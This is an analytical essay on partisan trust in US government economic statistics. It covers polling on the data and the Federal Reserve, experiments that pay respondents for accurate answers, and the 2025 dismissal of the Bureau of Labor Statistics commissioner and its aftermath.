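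Republicans' trust in the agencies was almost the same under Trump both times and much lower under Biden. Democrats' trust also fell when Trump returned, but in 2020, while he was in office, they had trusted the agencies more than Republicans did. Within about two weeks of the 2020 poll, Marketplace and Edison found that Biden's supporters were far more likely than Trump's to distrust the government's economic data. Democrats may have associated economic figures with Trump and the agencies with career staff, including health officials in the middle of a pandemic. One Biden supporter told Marketplace that she similarly distinguished the government's economic data from what the president said.

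In the AP-NORC poll, about 60 percent of people said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if it was based in data, and 49 percent said so if scientists had verified it. Only 19 percent said so if federal agencies had verified it, down from 29 percent in 2024, according to AP-NORC's full results. Official statistics are data published by federal agencies, so how much people trust them could depend on whether they think first of the data or the agency.

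Only 12 percent said they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual because it came from someone they agreed with politically. This seems to conflict with the experiments on the credibility of polls, but people protecting an identity would not usually notice they were doing it, and few would admit it in a survey. The answers are better evidence of how people think they should judge facts than of how they actually judge them.

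Distrust also varies by subject. In *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them*, Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders (2026) report that 60 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans had little or no trust in the government's information about crime. For the federal budget, the figures were 61 and 42 percent. For vaccines, the figure was about six in ten among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. If people simply trusted the government when their own party held the presidency, Republicans should have trusted the vaccine information more than Democrats did.

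Supporters of the two parties could also distrust the same information for different reasons. Democrats may have objected to the administration's new vaccine advice, while some Republicans may have distrusted official vaccine advice for years. Partisans can also trust a government on one subject but not another. A Republican interviewed for the article trusted the administration on vaccines but disagreed with it on climate change, and said that some of Trump's other actions had made him more distrustful.

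### Confidence in the Federal Reserve

Gallup has asked about the chair of the Federal Reserve for longer than these polls have asked about economic data. Every April it asks Americans how much confidence they have in the chair to do or recommend the right thing for the economy. In *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, Binder, Couture and Smit (2025) analyzed the answers from 2001 to 2023. Every year, people who identified with the president's party had the most confidence in the chair, although chairs often serve under presidents of both parties.

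After adjusting for age, sex, education and income, Binder and colleagues found that members of the president's party were 24 points more likely than independents to have at least a fair amount of confidence in the chair. Members of the opposition party were only 4 points more likely than independents, a gap of 20 points between the parties. A college degree made a difference of 11 points. The party gap was about 16 points through 2008, 20 points from 2009 to 2019 and 31 points from 2020 on.

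Binder and colleagues found no sign that the gap between the parties changed after Trump began criticizing the Fed and its chair, Jerome Powell, on Twitter in 2019, though his attacks might have been expected to lower Republicans' confidence.

In the paper's own survey of 3,145 people on Prolific in January 2025, the pattern was gone. Half answered five days before Trump's inauguration and half five days after it. On a scale from 0 to 10, Democrats' average trust in the Fed's ability to stabilize inflation rose from 4.7 before the inauguration to 5.0 after it. Republicans' average rose from 4.1 to 4.3, and independents trusted the Fed least. In an April 2024 survey by Kuang and colleagues, which the paper describes, Republicans had said they would trust the Fed more if Trump won, and Democrats had said they would trust it less.

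Binder and colleagues suggest that the high inflation that began in 2021 may have done lasting damage to the Fed's standing among Republicans, or that Republicans have become more skeptical of expert institutions whoever is president. But it is too early to conclude that the old pattern has ended. Gallup's April polls come about three months after an inauguration, while this survey ended five days after one, when people still saw the economy as Biden's. The survey also used a different question and kind of sample. Gallup might have found the same delay if it had asked its usual question in January 2017 or January 2021.

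Republicans were far more hopeful about inflation than their opinion of the Fed would suggest. On average they expected prices to fall by 0.4 percent over the next year, while Democrats expected them to rise by 6 percent. When people explained how the election would affect inflation, many mentioned tariffs or simply Trump, and few mentioned monetary policy. In older data from the University of Michigan's consumer survey, adjusting for confidence in the Fed reduced the party gap in expected inflation only from 2.3 to 2.1 points. People's inflation forecasts seem to follow their opinion of the president more closely than their opinion of the Fed.

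Some people in the January survey read that Trump had first appointed Powell and that Biden had reappointed him. Binder and colleagues hoped this evidence of bipartisan support would raise trust, but it had no effect on trust and made Democrats think the Fed less independent. A fact meant to show that an institution is neutral can backfire if it names a politician the reader dislikes. Kuang and colleagues had slightly more success that month with messages about the Fed's structure and aims.

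### What repeated polls can show about cause

All of these series use a new sample each time, so they show how a group's average trust changed, but not how any individual's did. The average can change without anyone changing their mind, because people join and leave parties. For example, a Republican who distrusted everything about the Trump administration might call herself an independent in the next poll, which would raise average trust among the remaining Republicans.

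People switching parties cannot explain most of the fall among Democrats. Suppose 54 of every 100 Democrats trusted the data in March 2025 and nobody changed their mind about it. For trust to fall to 22 percent, 41 of those 54 would have had to leave the party while the other 46 all stayed. YouGov also weights its samples by the party people named around the time of the November 2024 election, which limits the effect of switching. Changes in group membership could affect the Marketplace comparison more, because Clinton's supporters in 2016 and Biden's in 2020 were not the same group.

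The harder problem is that much else changes along with the president. In 2025 Americans got a new administration, new tariffs, large cuts to the federal workforce and a fight over the jobs figures, all within months. A poll cannot separate the effects of these events on trust, because no group of Americans lived through the same year with a different president.

Repeated reversals in trust are better evidence of partisanship than a single one. Democrats who lost trust in 2025 might have been reacting to cuts that really could damage the data. But data quality cannot explain why Republicans' trust rose from 54 to 67 percent between September 2025 and early 2026, while experts were warning about the quality of the figures, or why it nearly doubled from 2016 to 2018, when the Bureau's methods stayed the same. Republicans might, however, have sincerely believed that Trump's appointees would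 report the figures more honestly.

Beliefs about the people in charge could divide the parties over official figures even if nobody was protecting an identity. Polls alone are not enough to distinguish these beliefs from reluctance to credit the other side, or from criticism of a president by people who privately believe the figures.

Experiments can fill part of this gap. Burnitt and colleagues' EPA experiment showed that a president's name can lower trust by itself, at least among Democrats reading about one regulation. Polls show that trust in real economic data has moved substantially in the same direction, but they don't show how much of that change the name alone would have caused.

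A survey that questioned the same people before and after an election would show whose trust changed and when. If trust fell mainly among Democrats who had followed the news about the statistical agencies, events at the agencies would be the better explanation. If it fell just as much among those who knew nothing about the agencies, party loyalty or a general dislike of the president would be a more likely cause. Asking the same question in other countries would also help, because these polls are all American and trust may follow the governing party less closely where the statistics office answers to parliament rather than to ministers.

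## Whether people believe what they tell pollsters

By early 2026, only 22 percent of Democrats told YouGov that they trusted the government's economic data. Some of the rest may not have doubted the data and only wanted to show disapproval of Trump. A Trump supporter who called the unemployment rate fake in 2016 may likewise have only wanted to show disapproval of Obama. Researchers call this expressive responding, which means giving a survey answer that supports one's party without believing it. If it accounts for much of the partisan gap, Democrats and Republicans disagree about the numbers less than they seem to. Identity-protective cognition, which concerns sincere beliefs, would then explain less of the gap.

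People sometimes give pollsters answers they are unlikely to believe. After Trump took office in 2017, the political scientists Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at his inauguration and at Obama's, and asked which was larger. Trump's crowd was obviously smaller, which made the question easier to check by eye than most disputes about statistics. About 15 percent of Republicans chose Trump's crowd, compared with 4 percent of Democrats.

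People can also give answers that favor their party without lying. Few remember the unemployment rate, so a Republican asked about it under a Democratic president may reason that bad presidents cause unemployment and name a high number. With more effort, he might have remembered that two of his neighbors had just found work and named a lower number. This convenient guess is motivated reasoning, and it could affect how he votes as well as what he tells a pollster.

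### Paying for correct answers

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, interviewers asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 percent. Over 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did.

In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) test whether people believe the partisan answers they give in surveys. They paid some participants for correct answers, so that giving a wrong answer to support a party would cost them money. If payment narrows the gap between the two parties' answers, some people must have known a less partisan answer or been able to work one out.

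The researchers ran the test on national probability samples in 2004 and 2008, when George W. Bush was president. Each time they asked for five figures, such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and limited the time so that people could not easily look them up. Correct answers earned $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in the direction that suited the person's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction. Over both experiments, bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 with it.

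Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, obtained similar results. They placed each answer on a scale from the most Democratic to the most Republican and measured the distance between the parties as a percentage of the scale. The two teams' gaps are therefore in different units, but the reductions are roughly comparable:

| Experiment | Gap without payment | Gap with payment | Reduction |
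|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, 2004 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 37% |
| Prior and colleagues, 2008 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 62% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2008 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, 2012 | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
| Bullock and colleagues, one question on unemployment under Obama | 36.6 | 23.4 | 36% |

In 2012 Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know," and the gap between the parties fell to 2.8. Nearly half of the answers in that group were "don't know," which the researchers placed at the middle of the scale. Moving half of all answers to the middle would by itself cut a gap of 5.8 to about 2.9. The extra drop suggests that many people knew they were guessing, but not that the parties' remaining answers moved closer together.

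The reductions in the table are also uncertain. Prior and colleagues' overall reduction of 5.4 points has a margin of error of about 5 points. Bullock and colleagues left out questions on which the unpaid group showed no partisan gap. The remaining questions are more likely to be ones on which chance had widened that group's gap, so the paid group's gap would tend to look smaller even if payment did nothing. Across 44 American studies of expressive responding, the average reduction was about a quarter, or about a third when researchers paid for correct answers.

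Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, object that most of the gaps in these early experiments were small even without payment, because the parties weren't disputing the questions. They argue that payment narrows the gaps much less, and sometimes not at all, when the dispute is strong. The gap on unemployment under Obama was much wider, and payment reduced it by about a third, though that drop could be due to chance.

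Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the questions for half of the 2008 participants. With that wording, payment and appeals for accuracy had only about half as much effect, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance, but disputes over official figures usually involve a president, so the results without Bush's name may be too optimistic.

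Payment and appeals made the most difference among people who knew a lot about politics. These people otherwise gave more biased answers than others did, but payment and appeals removed the link between knowledge and bias. This could help explain why better-informed people sometimes disagree more in surveys.

Prior and colleagues took this as a sign that informed people were giving answers they knew were wrong. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) disagree, although Sood worked on both papers. They found that partisan gaps in knowledge were roughly 40 percent smaller when the questions did less to encourage guessing. They argue that much of the excess comes from people who don't know the answer and guess in their party's favor.

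### Whose answer is correct

Researchers who pay for correct answers have to decide which answers count as correct, and for unemployment they use the official rate. Suppose a man thinks that true unemployment is 28 percent and that the Bureau's figure of 4.7 percent is a lie. If a researcher offers him $2 for the correct answer, he may say 4.7. The partisan gap then gets smaller, even though he still believes the rate is 28 percent and trusts the Bureau no more than before.

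Prior and colleagues have a partial reply, because simply asking people to be accurate worked about as well as paying them. In 2008, asking reduced bias to 3.4 points and payment reduced it to 3.8. But the request began by saying that the government gathers a lot of economic statistics and that the researchers wanted to know whether this information was reaching the public. Someone who distrusted the government could easily take that as a request for the government's figures. A similar appeal by Bullock and colleagues did not significantly reduce the gap.

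These experiments therefore show that some people know or can guess official figures better than their usual answers suggest, but not that those people believe the figures, let alone trust the agency that published them.

Prior and colleagues called their results "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy," because people who privately know an unwelcome fact can still use it when they vote. Malka and Adelman doubt that they will, arguing that people use facts to justify a loyalty they already have and switch justifications when they need to. A voter who has to admit that unemployment is low can say that the new jobs pay badly, or that the president had nothing to do with them.

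### Predicting figures before their release

*Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University. In April and May 2025, Graham recruited over 2,800 American adults through Prolific and asked them to predict the next official figures for unemployment, inflation and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Participants couldn't look up or remember the answers because the figures didn't exist yet. Graham offered a randomly chosen group $2 for a correct prediction.

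Democrats and Republicans had recently switched views on the economy, as they often do when the presidency changes parties. Some observers take such quick reversals as evidence that people are only expressing support for their party, not saying what they believe. If so, the people Graham paid should have made more similar predictions.

Payment made little difference to the partisan gap. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats in the unpaid group and 0.38 in the paid group, a drop small enough to be due to chance. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the average Republican was more positive than about 67 percent of Democrats without payment and 65 percent with it. When Graham looked only at whether people expected conditions to improve, stay the same or get worse, the gap was the same in both groups.

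The bonus was large enough to notice. People who could earn it spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey window, apparently to look for information. Graham also asked participants to write down their thoughts before predicting, and the paid and unpaid groups gave similar reasoning. He concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, though he could not rule out a small amount of expressive responding.

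People can sincerely hold biased beliefs. Republicans who expected Trump's policies to bring a boom and Democrats who expected a slump may both have believed what they told pollsters, whether they were protecting an identity, following different news or making a reasonable judgment about tariffs.

Graham's design also depends on the official figures, so a Democrat who thought Trump's officials would falsify the data should have predicted good figures, however bad she thought the economy was. If many Democrats had reasoned this way when money was at stake, the gap would have narrowed. Perhaps few expected falsified figures then, some months before Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Graham was studying views of the economy, so his results are only indirect evidence about trust in the agency.

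### Why paid inflation forecasts gave a different answer

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In September 2024, when Biden was president, they asked about 1,000 Prolific participants to forecast inflation for the coming year. They asked about 1,000 again in March 2025, under Trump, and about half of this second group had also been in the first. A year later, some participants would get a fixed $4, while others could get up to $10, depending on how close their forecasts were to the official figure.

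When respondents were not paid for accuracy, Democrats' average inflation forecast rose from 1.7 percent under Biden to 11.6 percent under Trump. Republicans' average fell from 6.0 percent to −2.1 percent, meaning they expected prices to drop. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties by about 70 percent, measured across the whole range of forecasts, and the difference between their averages was no longer statistically significant. Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk," their term for answers people give because being wrong costs them nothing.

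But payment may also have made people think harder. It narrowed the differences among members of the same party as well, as one would expect if people gave fewer careless answers. People with money at stake had a reason to look up a professional forecast of next year's inflation and copy it. Rholes and Wabitsch found that paid participants' forecasts were closer to the professionals'.

The two experiments differed in their questions as well as in the size of the reward. Rholes and Wabitsch asked only about inflation, while Graham combined three figures. In Graham's data, predictions of GDP growth best indicated what people thought of the economy in general, and answers about inflation were less stable. Many people may sincerely think that the economy is getting worse without having a firm inflation rate in mind. When the average Democrat in a survey predicts inflation of nearly 12 percent,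 the answer is probably more reliable as a sign of pessimism than as a measure of the exact rate they expect.

### The national economy and one's own finances

People know much more about their own finances than about the national economy, so they have less need to guess when asked about them. Saying they can pay their bills also does little to help or hurt a president. For both reasons, answers about personal finances should be less partisan than answers about the national economy.

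Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025), in *Economic evaluations and partisan faultfinding*, used Gallup's daily surveys from 2008 to 2018 to compare people's views of the national economy with their feelings about their own finances. They built a statistical model that predicted people's answers from their party, income, education, local unemployment rate and many other characteristics, then randomly shuffled the party labels to see how much worse the predictions became. By this measure, party was about twice as important for views of the national economy as for feelings about personal finances.

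Views of the national economy also reversed soon after Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Trump's in 2017, while answers about personal finances changed much less. For a few months during each reversal, party barely predicted what people thought of the economy. Zilinsky and Bisbee suggest that people were still working out which president to credit or blame.

Before 2013, Gallup asked all its participants about the president, then asked a long series of questions about their health before many of the questions about money. On January 1, 2013, it moved the health questions to a separate survey, and party immediately became a better predictor of what people said about their own finances. The expiration of Bush-era tax cuts at the same time may also have contributed, since Republicans in particular became gloomier. Still, a pollster who asks about official statistics right after asking about the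 president may get more partisan answers than one who asks about health in between.

Zilinsky and Bisbee could not tell expressive responding from sincere but convenient guesses, since they did not run an experiment. Nor are questions about personal finances free of partisanship. Urbatsch (2023), in *Partisan Biases among the Unemployed*, studied people without jobs, who would seem to have little reason to flatter the government. The figures come from many years of election surveys:

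| Unemployed people | Household finances better | Household finances worse |
|---|---|---|
| United States, president's party | 31% | 44% |
| United States, other major party | 17% | 58% |
| Britain, party in government | 30% | 23% |
| Britain, party not in government | 23% | 32% |

The difference was larger among people interested in politics. Lack of information is a poor explanation for it, because an unemployed person knows whether money is short. Expressive responding is a better explanation, but some people may honestly feel more hopeful about their situation when their own party is in power.

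### Paying people to read a table

Researchers have also tried paying people for correct answers about the kind of contingency table that Kahan used. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* describes an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans each read a table comparing COVID-19 cases in cities with and without a mask mandate. In some versions, the correct answer was that cases increased in the cities with a mandate, and in others that they decreased. Some participants could earn $1 for the correct answer, while the others were told that their answer would not affect their pay. The researchers predicted that payment would improve accuracy and that bias would rise less steeply with numeracy among participants who were offered the $1.

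The correct answer in this task does not depend on trusting an agency. A person who thinks masks are useless can report what the table shows, collect the dollar and keep the same opinion. Payment can therefore help show whether people who answer incorrectly could have answered correctly. It cannot show whether they were answering to support their side or just hadn't bothered to compare the rates, because the dollar discourages both.

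Two features of the design make such a test harder to interpret. Participants had to choose whether cities with a mandate "saw" an increase or a decrease in cases, and neither option mentioned cities without one. Someone who read the options literally could ignore half of the table. The researchers also chose their sample size by assuming that numerate people would be more biased, as in Kahan's original experiment. Stagnaro and colleagues later found almost no such effect, and if there is none, paying participants cannot reduce it.

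Nor does a correct reading imply trust in the data, as Khanna and Sood's paid participants showed.

### Testing trust when there is no correct answer

Whether someone trusts the Bureau of Labor Statistics is a question with no correct answer, so researchers can't pay people for getting it right. They can instead ask people to be honest or look for behavior that would make sense only if people meant what they said.

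Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, used several such methods to study distrust of another official number, the vote count in the 2020 presidential election. They tested whether people who said fraud had decided the election really believed it. Paying respondents to give the official answer would have proved little, since these people said it was false.

Besides asking people to be honest, Graham and Yair ran a list experiment. In this method, researchers show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with, not which ones. Half of the lists include an extra statement, in this case about fraud, so the difference between the two average counts gives the share of people who agree with it. If the average is 1.9 without the extra statement and 2.2 with it, about 30 percent agree with it, and nobody has had to say so openly. Graham and Yair also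 let people bet on predictions that had grown out of the fraud claims.

Researchers found little expressive responding among people who said that fraud had decided the election. Nearly all of them seemed to believe it. People can therefore sincerely reject an official count, even when the claim against it comes from a party leader. But Trump's claims about the election were far more prominent than most complaints about economic data, and people with only a vague opinion of the Bureau may be quicker to say whatever suits their party.

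A similar bet could test distrust of economic figures, as long as the participant accepts the evidence that will settle it. Someone who calls the official jobs figures fake could bet that the gap between them and a private company's payroll count will be larger than it was under the previous president. A person who refuses may still be sincere, since some people dislike gambling or distrust the company too.

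Researchers can also test how much people rely on an institution's figures when they are paid for accuracy. Rholes and Wabitsch asked participants to forecast inflation, showed them the Federal Reserve's projections, and then asked for a second forecast. Among participants who weren't paid for accuracy, Democrats appeared to learn more from the Fed than Republicans did. Payment largely removed this difference because paid Democrats changed their forecasts less. Unpaid Democrats may have exaggerated their trust in the Fed, or those paid for their first forecast may have started closer to the Fed's projections and had less reason to move. Even a better version of this test would not separate trust in the Fed's honesty from trust in its forecasting ability.

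Prior and colleagues cite research by Gerber and Huber, who found that spending rises after an election in places where many people supported the winner. Those people seem to believe in their optimism enough to act on it. But spending reflects what people expect from the economy, and they could be just as optimistic without trusting official statistics. Donations, like those in the EPA experiment, reflect people's judgment of the agency more directly, although people may also donate to make a point.

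People can also use figures they distrust. A retiree who thinks the government understates inflation will still accept a pension increase based on the official rate. Researchers who counted this as trust would make the opposite mistake from a pollster who takes every angry answer literally.

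## When politicians attack a statistics agency

Some of the distrust that people report to pollsters may be reasonable, because governments sometimes interfere with statistics. An American dispute over interference began on August 1, 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced in *The Employment Situation* (2025) that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. The bureau also cut its estimate of May's gain from 144,000 jobs to 19,000 and of June's from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000.

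That afternoon President Trump dismissed the Bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom Biden had nominated. He wrote that the figures were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad." He also accused her of faking earlier figures to help his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, in the 2024 election. In an interview that the blog Conversable Economist quotes, McEntarfer recalls thinking at first that he was only threatening to fire her, then finding a termination letter among the emails she had missed.

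The accusation and the dismissal give people different reasons for distrust. Trump's accusation, if true, means that the figures from before August 1 were false. The dismissal gives people a reason to doubt later figures even if the earlier ones were honestly produced, because every later commissioner knows they can be fired over an unwelcome number.

### How the Bureau estimates the number of jobs

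The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, but the number of jobs comes from a separate survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025), the Bureau asks employers each month how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th, and has only 10 to 16 days to collect answers before it prepares a first estimate. It usually publishes that estimate on the first Friday of the next month.

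In 2024, about 60 percent of participating employers answered in time for the first estimate. The Bureau published a second estimate a month later, when 89 percent had answered, and a third a month after that, when 91 percent had. If the employers who answer late have hired fewer people than those who answered on time, the estimate goes down. Manning and Mance, in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, point out that some employers cannot meet the first deadline because their pay period has not ended. Both work at the Bureau, and they regard revisions as a strength of the survey.

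The Bureau also adjusts for the seasons. Schools let many workers go every summer, so the Bureau has to estimate how large a drop in June is normal, and new reports can change that estimate. Once a year it corrects the whole series using unemployment insurance tax records, which nearly all employers have to file. This correction, called a benchmark revision, picks up business openings and closings that the survey missed. Until then, the Bureau uses a statistical model to estimate their effect.

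Since 2003, the first and third estimates for a month have differed by 51,000 jobs on average, so the cuts to the May and June estimates were unusually large. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said they were the largest since 1968. Horrigan (2025) disputes this in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*. June's cut was the largest since 2003 outside the pandemic, but it ranked only 23rd among revisions of its kind since 1979. Horrigan worked at the Bureau for 33 years and discloses this in the article.

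Nearly half of the May and June revisions came from government employers, mainly in state and local education. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also mentions the falling response rate, the share of selected employers who agree to take part and provide data. It fell from about 58 percent before 2020 to 43 percent in 2024. The Congressional Research Service says this did not cause the monthly revisions. An employer who never answers can make the survey less precise, but cannot change an estimate by answering late. Separately, late answers have become more common. According to Horrigan, the share of participating employers who meet the first deadline has fallen from about 70 percent before the pandemic to 60 percent.

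Even in a survey this large, a monthly change must be at least about 136,000 jobs to be distinguishable from zero. The original gains for May and June were barely above that threshold, and the gain for July was well below it. A reader who knew this would have put less weight on the good news in June and been less surprised when it disappeared.

### The administration's reasons

On the day of the dismissal, the White House published *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025), which argued that under McEntarfer the Bureau had repeatedly published optimistic figures and quietly lowered them later. The largest example was a benchmark revision that cut 818,000 jobs from the estimate for the year ending in March 2024. The White House also said that the high first estimates for May and June 2025 had encouraged the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates high. The Fed does use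 these figures, so even unintentional errors can affect policy.

The White House also listed lapses in how the Bureau of Labor Statistics released its data, some of which did happen. The Bureau has confirmed that five files of inflation and earnings data went online 32 minutes early in May 2024 because a contractor began processing them too soon. That August, it posted the 818,000-job revision more than half an hour late. Bloomberg's *Fair Access to US Data Questioned Yet Again After Delayed Report* (2024) reported that at least three banks got the number by telephone in the meantime. Traders had good reason to complain, but releasing a figure to some people early doesn't make it false.

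In NOTUS's *'You Will Mislead People'*, a Labor Department official made a different complaint: the department had learned of the Bureau's problems from the media, not from McEntarfer. This complaint and the lapses support a charge of poor management. The charge of rigging the figures is much more serious and requires evidence that someone could have altered them and did.

### What a commissioner sees and when

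Commissioners serve four-year terms and are the Bureau's only political appointees. Past officials say in Treasury & Risk's *Changes Don't Come Easy to the BLS* (2025) that commissioners take almost no part in compiling the data. They see the numbers after the statisticians have finished, then brief the White House economic team the day before a major release. In *Former BLS Chief Recounts Shock of Getting Fired Over Jobs Data* (2025), from the same publication, McEntarfer describes her briefing that Thursday. The president's advisers asked when revisions had last been so negative and whether small businesses accounted for most of them. She thought these were normal questions for economists to ask.

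Current Bureau employees gave the same account of a commissioner's access in a statement quoted by NPR Illinois (2025). The American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025) also gave that account. Most of these witnesses work for the Bureau, used to lead it or belong to the same profession, so they have some interest in defending it. William Beach is the most useful of them because Trump appointed him commissioner in his first term. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner*, Beach called Trump's claim "just not possible." He had said much the same in Axios' *Why U.S. jobs numbers get revised* in October 2024, while Biden was president.

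A commissioner can still influence how the public sees a figure. Erica Groshen, who held the post under Obama, changed the text of the monthly report to draw attention to the combined revision for the two previous months. A commissioner who wanted to please a president could presumably make the same information harder to find. Changing the numbers themselves would require help from many of the people who collect and process them.

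Trump said the 818,000-job revision came out after the election, but Good Morning America points out that the Bureau published it on August 21, 2024, about eleven weeks before. Someone faking data to help Harris would be unlikely to have reported before the vote that the economy under Biden had created far fewer jobs than people thought. In February 2025, the Bureau reduced the revision to just under 600,000, which was better news for Democrats but came too late to help them in the election.

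In September 2025, after McEntarfer had left, the Bureau estimated that it had overstated job growth in the year to March 2025 by 911,000. The White House argued in *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right* (2025) that the revision proved both that the Bureau was "broken" and that Biden's economy had been a disaster. The White House could consistently use a fuller count to criticize an earlier survey, but the cuts to the May and June job figures had also come partly from fuller information. Anyone who accepts the revision that hurt Biden but calls the one that hurt Trump rigged needs a reason other than which president each one hurt.

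### The Bureau after McEntarfer

William Wiatrowski, a longtime deputy commissioner, led the Bureau while Trump looked for a replacement. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a frequent critic of the Bureau and the chief economist of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Newsday reports that the White House withdrew the nomination in September 2025 after sharp criticism of Antoni's qualifications. Some Republicans had also opposed the nomination.

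In January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto to head the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Matsumoto was an economist who had worked at the Bureau since 2015 and was on leave to advise the White House. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto to Head Agency* (2026), Trump said he would "QUICKLY fix the long history of issues" at the Bureau. In *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026), delivered at a Senate hearing in June, Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the Bureau would announce each change in advance and publish the research behind it.

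The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on August 7 by 51 votes to 47, and he took office four days later. It had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 to 8, but comparing the two votes is misleading because senators voted on Matsumoto together with dozens of other nominees (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). A few hours before the vote on Matsumoto, the Bureau had announced its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

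The Bureau continued to publish bad news under Matsumoto. On December 4, 2026, it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. It also revised its figures for September and October down by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). An agency falsifying data to please Trump would be unlikely to publish such a report. People who feared falsification after the dismissal therefore have less reason to fear it, though a single report cannot rule out subtler pressure.

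There are better reasons to worry about the accuracy of data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mutikani reports that over a third of the Bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after layoffs and resignations. The Bureau had already reduced the sample for its main inflation index and stopped publishing about 350 other indexes. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it could not collect household data, so it failed to publish a monthly unemployment rate for the first time. The administration had also closed the advisory boards where outside economists suggested improvements.

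Each of these events supports a different kind of doubt:

| Event | Reason to doubt the figures' honesty? | Reason to doubt their accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Large monthly revisions | Very little | Yes, for first estimates |
| Early or selective release | No, but some traders gain an advantage | No |
| Dismissal after a weak report | Yes, for later figures | Only if experienced staff leave or methods get worse |
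| Smaller samples and fewer senior staff | No | Yes |

The polls on trust in economic data do not separate these doubts.

### An estimate of what the dismissal cost

In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the dollar value of the trust lost because of the dismissal. In an event study, they compared an index of economic policy uncertainty just before and just after the dismissal. The index rises when a larger share of newspaper articles contain terms related to economic policy uncertainty.

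The index averaged 251 in the week before August 1 and 378 in the week that began that day. This rise of about 127 points was the fifth largest of 482 such changes around jobs reports since 1985. The researchers then subtracted the part they could attribute to other news. Based on how the index had responded to earlier revisions, they estimated that the revisions to May and June accounted for about 8 points, which left 118.

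Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor, announced her resignation the same afternoon, and other events that week may also have raised uncertainty. To allow for these, the researchers searched Google News for that week's articles containing the word "uncertainty." Of the 253 they found, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau, so they attributed the same share of the remaining rise, 18.6 percent or 22 points, to the dismissal.

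They converted those 22 points into lost output with an estimate from earlier research, in which a 90-point rise lasting a month went with a 1.1 percent fall in industrial production. Scaling this down to 22 points and one week gives a fall of about 0.06 percent:

22 ÷ 90 × 1.1% × 12 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.062%

With a gross domestic product of about $31.1 trillion, this is a loss of $19.3 billion. The Bureau's budget was $704 million, so the loss was about $27 for every budget dollar, which the researchers report as "about $25."

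The result depends heavily on two of these choices. The last column below divides the researchers' own alternative estimates by the Bureau's budget:

| Share of the rise due to the dismissal | How long the rise lasted | Lost output | Loss per budget dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6% (their preferred estimate) | One week | $19.3 billion | $27 |
| 70.4% (articles about McEntarfer compared with Kugler) | One week | $73.2 billion | $104 |
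| 100% | One week | $103.9 billion | $148 |
| 18.6% | One month | $83.6 billion | $119 |

Bloom and colleagues call their preferred estimate conservative, partly because the public lost only some of its trust and the Bureau's data have many other uses. But the estimate could be too high. Some of the 47 articles were probably about the weak jobs report rather than the dismissal. The calculation assumes that the whole economy shrinks by the same percentage as industrial production, which is only part of the economy. It also assumes that a week of uncertainty would hold output down for a full year.

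A more basic problem is that the study did not measure trust. A front-page story about the dismissal can raise an index of newspaper articles even if every business keeps using the Bureau's figures as before. The study is good evidence that the dismissal was major economic news, but weak evidence for any particular dollar amount. The ratio also does not mean that another dollar for the Bureau would return $25, because a larger budget would not necessarily have prevented the dismissal or restored the lost trust.

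The team included Groshen, who had signed a statement with Beach calling the dismissal "without merit," and two people who work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that usually favors Republicans.

### Telling people about the dismissal

An experiment can come closer to measuring what people believe. In *Perceived Government Statistics Reliability and Economic Expectations*, Liang (2025) registered a plan to have 160 people read about McEntarfer's dismissal, Trump's reasons for it and the nomination of a conservative critic of the Bureau. Another 40 would read about a routine decision to stop publishing some price indexes. Before and after reading, everyone would forecast the first estimate of job growth for August 2025 and the later figure based on tax records, earning more for accurate forecasts.

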